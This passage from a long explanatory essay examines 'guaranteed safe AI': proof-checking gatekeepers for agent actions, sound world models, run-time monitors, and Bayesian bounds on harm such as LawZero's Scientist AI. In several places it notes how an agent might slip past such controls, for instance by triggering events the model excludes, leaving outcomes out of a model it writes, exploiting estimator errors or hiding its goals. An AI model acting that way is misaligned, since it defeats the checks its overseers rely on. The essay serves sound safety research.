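The gatekeeper has to write the statement to be proved, using its own rule, its own world model and the exact action it is about to carry out. Otherwise an agent could ask for an £80 refund and attach a valid proof about an £8 refund.

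Timing is also harder for actions than for code. A proof about a program stays valid as long as the program and the safety policy don't change, but a proof about an action depends on the state of the world at that moment. The certificate for the £80 refund no longer holds a minute later if another £30 has gone out. The gatekeeper therefore has to check the certificate against current records and keep them from changing until it has added the payment to the pending total. If two copies of the gatekeeper read the same records and each approves £80, both proofs are valid for those records, but the day's total could reach 380 + 40 + 80 + 80 = £580.

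### What else has to hold

For the shop to rely on its cap, six conditions must hold each time the gatekeeper approves a refund.

| Condition | What could happen without it | What can establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The formal action matches what the gatekeeper carries out | The verifier checks 8,000 pence, and the payment software pays £8,000 | Proof for the gatekeeper's own code, trust for the payment company's |
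| The true state is among those the verifier assumed | A colleague has refunded £60 by phone without recording it | Trust in records and sensors |
| The model includes every possible outcome | The connection drops, and the payment company pays the £80 twice | Mostly trust, supported by evidence |
| The rule holds in every outcome in the model | The £90 refund goes through, and the total may reach £510 | Proof |
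| A fallback stays available | The cap is used up, but another rule requires a refund the same day | Proof within the model, trust that the fallback works in practice |
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a false certificate for the £90 refund | Proof in part, then trust in a small program and the hardware |

The trusted base includes the conditions we take on trust and the assumption that the formal rule matches what the shop meant. If any of these fails, the proof will not reveal it, as with the household's forgotten insurance payment.

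*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, supports treating these conditions separately. It finds that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe to act on, because mistakes in observations, the record of the current state, the predicted effects or the execution of the action can each lead to an unsafe decision. Mistakes can also persist when the system updates itself. If the gatekeeper fails to add one refund to the pending total, every later check that day uses the wrong total. The condition about the true state must therefore hold again after each action.

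Cautious assumptions help when the state is uncertain, but they lead to more refusals. The shop doesn't know the pending amount, so it checks the whole range from £0 to £40. If slow confirmations widened that range to £100, the largest refund the gatekeeper could allow would fall from £80 to £20.

Missing outcomes are harder to guard against, because people can't check a case they haven't thought of. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has learned its model of a warehouse mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds what looks like a shortcut, and its model predicts that the route is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in its data drive there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified, and says that present methods either assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety,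 require full knowledge of how the environment behaves, or don't scale to large problems. A common remedy is to have the model include more outcomes than can really happen, but this also leads to more refusals.

A shield can detect some of these failures as they happen. If the water level rises by 3 litres in a second, the tank is doing something that the model excludes. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues counts this as a win for the controller, because it guarantees safety only in environments that fit the model. A shield built this way need not block anything from then on. In practice it seems better to switch to the fallback, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is inaccurate.

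The number of proofs is a poor guide to how much they cover. According to *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a blog article about a paper of the same name by Tobias Philipp, a supervised coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, and a prover settled 49,280 proof obligations about them. The proofs still missed several critical defects. That study concerns code, not an agent's actions, but the same can happen wherever people prove many statements but leave out one that matters.

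### How long the guarantee lasts

If the world model is right at every step, the induction argument covers a run of any length. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for cases where the model may be wrong. If the verifier has proved that the policy obeys the rule in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy obeys the rule in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

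If ε is 0.001, the model fails at most once in a thousand steps on average. The guarantee is then 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, over 10 steps, about 90% over 100 steps, and about 37% over 1,000 steps. To keep it at 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000.

The 37% is a lower limit. The actual figure can be higher because a wrong model does harm only if the error matters. For example, a refund that goes out twice on a quiet day still leaves the shop under its cap. But the formula requires that the chance of an error stays below ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If people know only the average chance for each step, and errors may be related in any way, the most they can guarantee is 1 − nε, which is zero with these numbers.

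Somebody also has to estimate ε, and proof alone can't do this. Showing with 95% confidence that errors occur less than once in 100,000 steps takes about 300,000 steps without an error, and the estimate holds only if future steps resemble past ones. Advocates of proof criticize testing for relying on the same assumption. The assumption may be easier to accept for a payment company's behaviour than for a new AI agent's, but the guarantee depends on it in both cases.

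Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying and approving a system for only a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or else shut down or move to a safe mode. They expect this to make the guarantee more reliable and the verification easier, since there are fewer future steps to check.

Dividing a run into shorter periods doesn't improve the odds by itself. Ten periods of 100 steps, each with a guarantee of about 90%, give the same 37% overall as before. The improvement has to come from checks and corrections between periods. Each night the shop can compare its records with the bank's, find the refund that somebody made by phone, and correct the model if the payment company has started to pay twice. An error then doesn't carry over to the next day. The length of the period can also depend on how well people know the model's accuracy. Delgrange proposes using measured limits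 on a model's error to decide how far ahead an agent may plan, so it could plan further in the main corridor than in the shortcut.

A proof that covers only a short period can also miss a danger just beyond it. The car may be provably safe for the next ten seconds but reach the cliff in eleven. The verifier therefore also has to prove that the period ends in a state from which the fallback can still keep the car safe.

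## How good must the world model be?

The world model has to include every possible event relevant to the rule, but it doesn't have to predict which will happen. It can leave out whatever the rule doesn't depend on, so the refund agent's model doesn't need to include the weather. Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to audit the model, or at least monitor the relevant parts while the system runs, because its assumptions may hold only some of the time.

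### What an auditor would look for

Suppose an AI agent drives a delivery van under the rule that it must never enter a closed railway crossing. The world model includes the van's speed v, its distance to the crossing and the deceleration a that the brakes can achieve. The van stops within v²/(2a). If the model allows any a from 2 m/s² (packed snow) to 7 m/s² (dry road), a van travelling at 10 m/s needs between about 7 and 25 metres to stop. The verifier therefore approves that speed only while the crossing is more than 25 metres away.

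The proof doesn't show whether 2 m/s² is the right lower limit for braking. On black ice the brakes might manage only 1 m/s², and the van would need 50 metres to stop. An auditor has to ask who measured the braking, on which roads and with what load. The model may also omit something, such as a downhill slope, or a term in it may be imprecise. If "distance to the crossing" is measured from a sensor two metres behind the front bumper, every reading is two metres too long. The model should also have a stated scope, such as paved roads only, so that the fallback can take over elsewhere.

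People can check a model this way only if they understand its parts. A neural network that predicts the next frame of a video has no line that states the grip of the tyres, and learned models tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest having language models write the world model as a program, which people can read. Delgrange would run a model checker on each program and return any faults to the language model for revision. Accuracy remains a problem, and so does trust, because an AI that both writes the model and proposes the actions could leave out an outcome that would cause its action to be blocked.

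### From no model to every possible world

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange world models in six levels, according to how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | What it could be for the van |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data and the code | A network trained on recordings of careful drivers |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that generates video of what follows each command |
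| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test against known science | A system that proposes braking models, tested by whether it gives the textbook formula enough weight |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | The braking model above, once engineers have checked every part |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof that tyres and roads of the stated kinds always allow at least 2 m/s² |
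| 5 | None, because the proof covers every possible world | A proof that the software never sends "brake" and "accelerate" together |

Level 5 gives the strongest guarantee, but only for rules that don't depend on the world. Nobody could prove that the van stops in every possible world, because in some of them the road has no friction.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" classes some approaches as guaranteed safe, some as borderline and some as inadequate. Every strategy it proposes would reach at least Level 2, where the guarantee may rest on a probability distribution over many models. It places engineers' handwritten models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. This rating seems generous, because Level 4 as defined requires a proof from the laws of physics, which engineers don't normally supply.

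A Level 4 model would start from current physics, which seems accurate for everything that today's AI systems affect. The rule would also require the system to stay within the range where those theories hold. The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation needed. One proposal for reducing it is to build models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

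### Accurate without being exact

Let R(s, a) be the set of outcomes that can follow in reality when the agent takes action a in state s, and M(s, a) the set that the model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if R(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) for every state and action. Whatever the verifier proves about all outcomes in M then holds for all outcomes in R, even if M contains many that never occur. The van's model meets this condition if real braking always lies between 2 and 7 m/s², although the model does not specify where in that range today's road falls.

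The model's states can also be coarser than real ones. The van's model uses one state to cover every situation in which the van is 30 metres from the crossing and travelling at 10 m/s, whatever it is carrying. This is sound if, whenever a real state x fits a model state y and x can turn into x′, the model lets y turn into some y′ that x′ fits. Every real sequence of events then has a counterpart in the model.

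A nondeterministic model lists possibilities without giving their odds. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. A nondeterministic model instead contains a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to show that the rule holds for all of them.

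Suppose a second rule forbids the van from hitting anyone. Its model could include every path a pedestrian might take at up to 3 m/s in any direction, with no prediction of what anyone intends. On packed snow the van takes 5 seconds to stop from 10 m/s, and in that time a pedestrian can cover 15 metres. The verifier would have to refuse that speed whenever somebody just ahead is within 15 metres of the van's path, which is nearly always the case on a busy street. At 2 m/s the van stops within a second, so only people within 3 metres of its path matter, and the van would be safe but very slow.

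In general, if G is the set of outcomes that obey the rule, the gatekeeper permits an action only when M(s, a) ⊆ G. Adding outcomes to M can never increase the number of permitted actions and often reduces it. If the van's model includes total brake failure, the verifier can't approve any movement towards the crossing. If the model allows every outcome whatever the van does, the verifier has to refuse even standing still. Better information can remove outcomes from M and so allow more actions. For example, a thermometer reading that rules out snow and ice might raise the minimum deceleration under braking to 5 m/s², and the van would then need only 10 metres to stop.

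### Can people write such models for the real world?

Critics doubt that sound and useful models are possible for the dangers that matter most, and they also complain that nobody has demonstrated such a system. They point out that a proof is about symbols, which describe the world only roughly. One of their examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to search part of the lander's computer system exhaustively for design errors. The results proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about a defective transistor in the same computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

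The engineers never tried to prove anything about the landing, so the example shows how narrow their guarantee was, not that a wider one is impossible. Self-driving cars are stronger evidence against wider guarantees, because companies have invested heavily in them and some use formal methods, yet nobody sells a car with a proof that it won't crash.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't show that people can write the assumptions down precisely enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. They conclude that if such an AI is possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. But the AI's knowledge might be stored in a network that nobody can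 audit. A sound model also has to cover every way of doing harm, even though an attacker needs only one plan that works.

The critics' case looks strongest in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they start. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations modelled a stripped-down cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm. Even a perfect simulator would need data about the body to start from. When researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain in 2024, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

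Advocates answer that a model has to be accurate but needn't be exact. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, they say, it would be enough to show that no pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells lets it in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximation usually rules out some acceptable actions. It is a far smaller task than simulating a body, but it still requires a reliable account of how proteins interact. It also covers only one route to harm, since somebody could insert dangerous DNA into cells by other means.

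Another reply is to have a biosafety board list approved sequences and to restrict the synthesis machine to that list. The verifier then only compares strings of letters and needs no model of biology. This looks workable, but proving that a sequence is on the list is much weaker than proving that the product is harmless. The board has to judge what is harmful, new sequences have to wait for approval, and somebody might join approved pieces into something the board would have refused. People also need to know that the actual machine matches the design in the proof, which may take physical inspection.

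### People who can be persuaded

Some advocates want gatekeepers for AI systems that can exploit human psychology. Critics have asked how to write a sound over-approximation of psychology, and nobody seems to have answered.

The pedestrian model works because there is a limit to how fast people can run. Psychologists know of no similar limit on what a person might do after reading a message. If the model lets readers do anything, it allows for someone emptying their bank account after reading a weather report, so the verifier has to reject the report. Ruling this out would require a law of human behaviour without exceptions. Sometimes people can limit the consequences instead. A bank that holds large transfers for two days gives customers time to cancel, whatever persuaded them to send the money, but the delay doesn't address other kinds of harm.

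A list of approved messages works for an agent that reminds patients of appointments, but not for one that has to answer new questions. Even with a fixed list, an agent might influence people by choosing which message to send and when. Some advocates would also require a proof that an answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. This leaves little room for manipulation, but it works only for questions with a single right answer. Advocates accept that natural language is too open for formal verification and that chatbots are a poor fit. They see more promise in electricity grids and supply chains, which engineers understand much better.

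### Checking that reality still fits the model

Even a carefully audited model can stop matching reality. Its users can watch for this, and Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, worked out how to derive the necessary checks from the verified model itself. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let m be the most the tank can hold and x the amount in it now. At least once every ε seconds, the controller chooses a flow f, which is positive when the tank is filling. In the model the level changes at exactly the rate f, and the controller must choose

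−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The upper limit is safe because a flow of (m − x)/ε adds at most m − x in ε seconds. If a 100-litre tank contains 99 litres and a new flow is chosen every 2 seconds, the flow can be at most 0.5 litres a second.

It wouldn't help to monitor the rule itself, because by the time a sensor shows more than 100 litres the tank has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors instead:

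- The controller monitor checks the chosen flow before it takes effect. If the controller asks for 0.8 litres a second at 99 litres, the system substitutes an action already proved safe.
- The model monitor compares successive readings. A tank with 90 litres and a flow of 0.5 should hold 91 litres two seconds later. If it holds 93, which is more than measurement error can explain, something is happening that the model excludes, and the fallback takes over.
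- The prediction monitor allows for errors before the next reading. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1 litres a second, a choice of 0.5 at 99 litres could bring the tank to 100.2 litres. The monitor rejects it and accepts at most 0.4.

A theorem prover derives the monitors and proves them correct, so only simple arithmetic is left to do at run time. This is safer than writing them by hand. For instance, the model sets a clock to zero at the start of each cycle, and a person could easily write a monitor that wrongly checks that the clock still reads zero at the end.

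An older scheme called Simplex switched between a trusted and an untrusted controller. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs because its monitors are proved correct and check the whole model as well as the controls. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs to the program that runs and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings fit the model, and the monitors check that fit.

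The guarantee still requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model, such as the 0.1 litres a second above, and Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible without one. Without a limit, the monitors still detect a mismatch at each reading, but the fallback may come too late. Monitoring therefore replaces the assumption that the model is right with the weaker assumption that its error never exceeds a stated amount.

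*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) applies these monitors to an agent that learns by trial and error. At each step, the program checks whether the last change in the world fits the model. If it does, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. If it doesn't, the agent may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe, both while learning and afterwards, as long as the model is accurate.

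This was tested on a simulated car that has to follow another car without hitting it. After 100,000 training steps, the learned behaviour was run from 12,848 starting states. A second test added a random shift of two units in the distance between the cars, with a probability of 5%, which the model didn't include.

| Agent | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
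| With monitors, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, random shifts | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, random shifts | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was right and nearly every crash when it was slightly wrong. But the agent usually lost the car in front, which limited its usefulness. When the shifts had a probability of 50%, crashes rose to 41, or to 34 for a version that rewarded the agent for returning to conditions the model covers.

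Letting the agent do anything once the model fails makes some sense for a car that has to learn how to recover, because the actions proved safe may no longer be safe. It seems a bad choice for an agent that might be hostile, because the agent could escape its restrictions by causing something the model excludes. Switching to a fallback, as ModelPlex does, avoids this problem. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on Fulton and Platzer's method and pairs the controller monitor with a fallback policy.

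Monitoring also works only if errors can be detected before they cause harm. A van's sensors can detect within a fraction of a second that it is braking worse than expected, but a synthesis machine cannot detect an error in the model of a virus before the harm occurs.

### Learned models with certificates

Nobody can write down everything a kitchen robot might meet, so researchers often train world models on recordings instead. An agent that searches such a model for the best plan tends to choose plans that rely on the model's mistakes. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, the search can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

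A world model can have high overall accuracy and still lead an agent to choose the wrong action. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse which action looks best. If the true scores of two routes are 0.501 and 0.500, an error of 0.002 can make the worse route look better, but the same error makes no difference if the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The error therefore has to be small compared with the difference between the options' scores. The paper's test approves a change in behaviour only if it is an improvement in every candidate world.

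A world model can also make realistic predictions that lead to bad decisions. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, studied models that predict the result of an action by generating a video. In one case, a sharp video showed a robot arm reaching its target, but the action failed when the arm carried it out. A blurred video from another version of the model led to the best action available. Their certificate tests whether to trust a model by comparing the planner with each fixed alternative. It subtracts a penalty from the planner's predicted advantage. The penalty grows with the model's estimated error and with how poorly the training data cover the actions being compared. They trust the model if the remaining advantage is high enough for every alternative.

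In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, the trusted decisions scored on average 0.06 below the best available, compared with 0.38 for the others. In a robot arm task, the average gaps were 0.07 and 0.38. The certificate covers the quality of a decision, not its safety, so an action can be close to the best available and still break a rule.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies the world model implicit in an agent's behaviour, one transition at a time. It estimates how likely one state is to follow another from how the agent handles a set of n related goals. The error is at most 1/(2(n + 1)) plus a term that depends on how well the agent performs. With 99 goals, the first term is 0.005. An auditor could in principle use this to approve only the certified parts of an otherwise unreadable model.

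Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, check a learned model while a robot is running. Their program compares the state that the model predicted with the state inferred from the cameras. The larger the recent errors, the wider the margin it sets around the next prediction. It then judges the proposed action by the worst state within that margin, and if that state is too dangerous, a safe policy takes over.

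Cao and Bansal first tested their method on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. A rival method treats disagreement among several models as a warning, but the models agreed on wrong predictions and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's method detected the prediction error and steered the car away. They also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the best rival method rescued half as many of the attempts that would otherwise have failed as theirs did.

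The accompanying guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used for the real arm, it is that in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the margin in at most 45% of steps plus an amount that shrinks as the run gets longer. It also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. The authors state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

For software agents, *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) uses a set of possible situations instead of a single model. Suppose an agent remembers that a folder holds temporary files and that a certain address should receive a report. The folder may have been shared since then, and somebody may have planted the address. The agent may take an action such as deleting the files only if it is safe in every situation that hasn't been ruled out. Otherwise the agent looks for a harmless check that would show whether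 the action is safe, such as finding out who owns the folder.

The probability of an unsafe action is at most α + β, where β is the probability that the true situation is never proposed as a candidate, and α is an upper limit on the probability that the list drops it once proposed. In a simulator with α set to 5%, SafeCommit acted unsafely in 2.6% of cases, compared with 41.2% for an agent that trusted the most likely situation. Without the extra checks, SafeCommit had to fall back in 52.8% of cases. With an average of about one check for every two cases, it never had to. But the main experiment always included the true situation among the candidates, so β was zero. On a real computer, someone would have to estimate β.

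## Can a bound on the probability of harm replace a proof?

Nobody can yet write a single model of viruses or persuasion that is sure to include everything that might happen. An alternative is to keep many candidate theories of the world, weight each by how well it fits the evidence, and refuse an action if its probability of harm is too high under any plausible theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows when such a rule comes with a guarantee.

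They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If that expert is in the minority, a vote can approve a disastrous action. But the most pessimistic expert's estimate of the risk is never lower than the correct expert's. Always following the pessimist would block almost every action, so the method drops theories that the evidence has made implausible.

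### Three theories about a spray

An AI agent that runs an orchard proposes spraying a new pesticide. Harm means that a spraying kills the neighbour's beehive, and the gatekeeper accepts a risk of up to 10%. Under the three candidate theories, a spraying kills a hive 1%, 20% or 50% of the time. Each theory starts with a weight, or prior, of one third. Researchers spray four test hives, and all four survive.

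Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to this result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

| Chance that a spraying kills a hive | Probability of four survivals | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99⁴ = 0.961 | 67.0% |
| 20% | 0.8⁴ = 0.410 | 28.6% |
| 50% | 0.5⁴ = 0.063 | 4.4% |

The weighted average of the three risks is 8.6%, so a gatekeeper that averages lets the agent spray. A cautious gatekeeper uses the highest risk among the plausible theories. That risk is 50% if it keeps all three theories and 20% if it drops the last, so it refuses either way. If the 20% theory is true, four hives in a row would survive 41% of the time, and the averaging gatekeeper would approve a spray with twice the permitted risk.

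A caution parameter α, between 0 and 1, determines which theories count as plausible. The gatekeeper ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all heavier ones. With a smaller α, the gatekeeper keeps more theories, so the agent has to wait longer.

| Rule | Survivals in a row before the agent may spray | Guaranteed chance that the estimate never falls below the true risk |
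| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 4 | None |
| α = 0.1 | 11 | 70% |
| α = 0.02 | 19 | 94% |
| α = 0.002 | 30 | 99.4% |

If the 20% theory is true, 19 hives in a row survive only 1.4% of the time.

### Where the guarantee comes from

Let wᵢ be the weight of theory i given the evidence so far, and hᵢ the probability under theory i that the proposed action causes harm. For the true theory, these are w\* and h\*. Both of the paper's main results assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero.

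The first result applies to independent observations from a source that doesn't change. The gatekeeper picks the theory j with the largest product wⱼhⱼ and uses hⱼ as its estimate. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so wⱼ ≤ w\*. Since j has the largest product, wⱼhⱼ ≥ w\*h\*, so hⱼ ≥ h\* and the estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The result gives no figure for how much data is enough. After four hives, this rule picks the 20% theory, and its estimate would be too low if the 50% theory were true.

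The second result doesn't require independent observations, which an agent rarely has because each action affects what it sees next. Bad luck can reduce the true theory's weight, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues explain this by comparing the inverse of the weight, 1/w\*, to the price of a share that doesn't rise on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, investors could make an expected profit by buying the share and waiting, which contradicts the assumption.

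Therefore, if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays among the plausible ones with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest risk among them is at least the true risk, at every step and for every action. In the orchard the prior is 1/3, so with α = 0.02, δ can be any value above 0.06, which gives the 94% in the table. This percentage doesn't shrink as the agent takes more actions.

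### A slot machine that explodes

The paper tests the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each reward also includes random noise. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and each counts as a theory with the same prior. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls. The gatekeeper blocks every arm whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and the game also ends if it blocks all ten.

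The results are averages over 10,000 games. Even a gatekeeper that knew the hidden list often let the machine explode when the threshold was 10%. This is expected, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. With stricter thresholds, this gatekeeper prevented nearly all explosions. Averaging over the theories prevented all explosions at strict thresholds but often failed to prevent them at looser ones.

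The cautious rule's performance depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward and sometimes the reverse. The cautious rule therefore showed no clear advantage over the simpler averaging rule at settings where an agent can still get something done.

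The guarantee was also of little use at those settings. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, and for α above about 0.001 the formula guarantees nothing. In practice, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the formula guaranteed, but this high success rate came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

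### A gatekeeper without goals

In practice, an AI system would have to estimate the probability of harm, and a system with its own goals might understate the risk of an action that served them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how probable statements are. It would learn from a fixed dataset, keep no memory between questions and get no reward for the effects of its answers.

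To check another AI's action, the predictor would first work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. It would then estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. A simpler AI with narrower limits could serve as the fallback. The predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because otherwise the agent could find ways around it.

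The 2025 proposal mostly averages over theories about the world instead of using the most pessimistic plausible one. Bengio and colleagues argue that averaging avoids the overconfidence of a system that settles on a single explanation. That is an improvement over an ordinary neural network, but in the orchard, averaging allowed the spray after four hives. They also say that more research is needed to find out whether such a guardrail can guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

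### What LawZero has proved and built

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two parts. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, which may be misleading, and a neutral estimator assigns them probabilities. The training data record who said what, so "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth" counts as a fact but Ptolemy's claim doesn't.

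One difficulty is that a forecast can make itself come true. To avoid rewarding the estimator for exploiting this, the designers would ask it during training how probable an event would be if it gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the main theoretical result since then. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold compared with withholding it. An increase in probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, as does an increase from one in a million to two in a million. The rule is therefore sensitive to small increases in the probability of rare disasters, but it depends on the assumption that withholding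 an answer is safe.

The theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that lets too much harm past this guardrail. It states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a chatbot harms 100 users through 100 messages each, and the predictor has to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper also argues that C is small, because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

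Assuming C is finite, the proof takes only a few lines. Nobody can compute C or R in practice, and tests could show that R is large but not that it is small. The theorem also measures harm by the ideal Bayesian prediction from the available data, not by what really happens, so a predictor can meet the theorem's standard and still miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The 2024 bound does concern the true risk, but it requires the most pessimistic plausible theory. The 2026 guardrail uses a single averaged estimate, so the two results don't combine into one guarantee.

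Other guardrail designs are closer to the cautious rule. *SAGE* (2026) scores each possible response to a request by its highest expected harm over a set of plausible probability distributions.

According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. LawZero reports that Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million, and in July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. The Scientist AI is still in development, and the slot machine with 1,024 theories is the only test of a guardrail in these four papers.

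### If no candidate is true

The 2024 paper shows what can happen when the true theory is missing from the set being considered. In a version of its example, the risk is 10% under one theory and 90% under the other, while the true risk is 50%. Each harmless trial multiplies the first theory's weight relative to the second by nine, and each harmful trial divides it by nine. Whenever harmless trials outnumber harmful ones by two, the first theory has 81 times the weight of the second, and the rule for independent data estimates the risk at 10%. More data doesn't help, because the weights keep swinging forever and each theory's weight comes arbitrarily close to 100% infinitely often. However small α is, the cautious rule will at times keep only the 10% theory.

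Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that their theories can be any length and use natural language, mathematics and computer code, which is enough to express every known scientific model. This makes a missing theory less likely, but it also makes the guarantee harder to use. The prior they favour roughly halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description. A true theory 100 bits long would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. A useful theory of how a virus spreads would surely need many more than 100 bits.

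In the orchard, this would be less of a problem than it sounds, because making α ten times smaller requires only about 11 more surviving hives. But some theories agree with the true one about everything observed so far and predict disaster only for the new action. Existing data can't count against these theories, and a small α may keep them in the set forever. The 2024 paper lists the resulting over-caution first among its open problems and suggests that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless. Some over-caution may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for policies that no algorithm can decide, blocking every forbidden output also excludes infinitely many permissible ones.

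### Harm, approximation and small risks

All of this mathematics treats harm as a yes-or-no event that somebody else has to define. The 2024 paper doesn't require a written definition, but it requires data that carry information about harm, and it leaves producing such data to future work. The theories can include ambiguity about what counts as harm. If "harm" might include weakening a hive as well as killing it, then under some theories weakening will count as harm.

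The interpretations "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. With a small α, the gatekeeper keeps both, so it can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

The 2026 paper accepts that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the predictor's training. This seems too optimistic when the guardrail faces a capable agent, which may search for harmful actions that the definition doesn't cover.

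The probabilities can only be approximate, because exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for large sets of theories. The cautious rule is especially demanding, since the program has to find the most pessimistic plausible theory while the agent waits. If it misses that theory, the estimate may be too low without any sign of error. The 2024 paper suggests adding safety margins and withholding approval when the uncertainty is large, but it leaves open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimator.

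Small risks also add up over many actions, as do small chances of a wrong model. To keep the total risk over 1,000 actions below 1%, the threshold for each action would have to be about one in 100,000. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could together cause unacceptable harm. They require a separate check on the whole run and suggest giving the run a fixed risk budget, with each answer using part of it.

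### What is lost and gained

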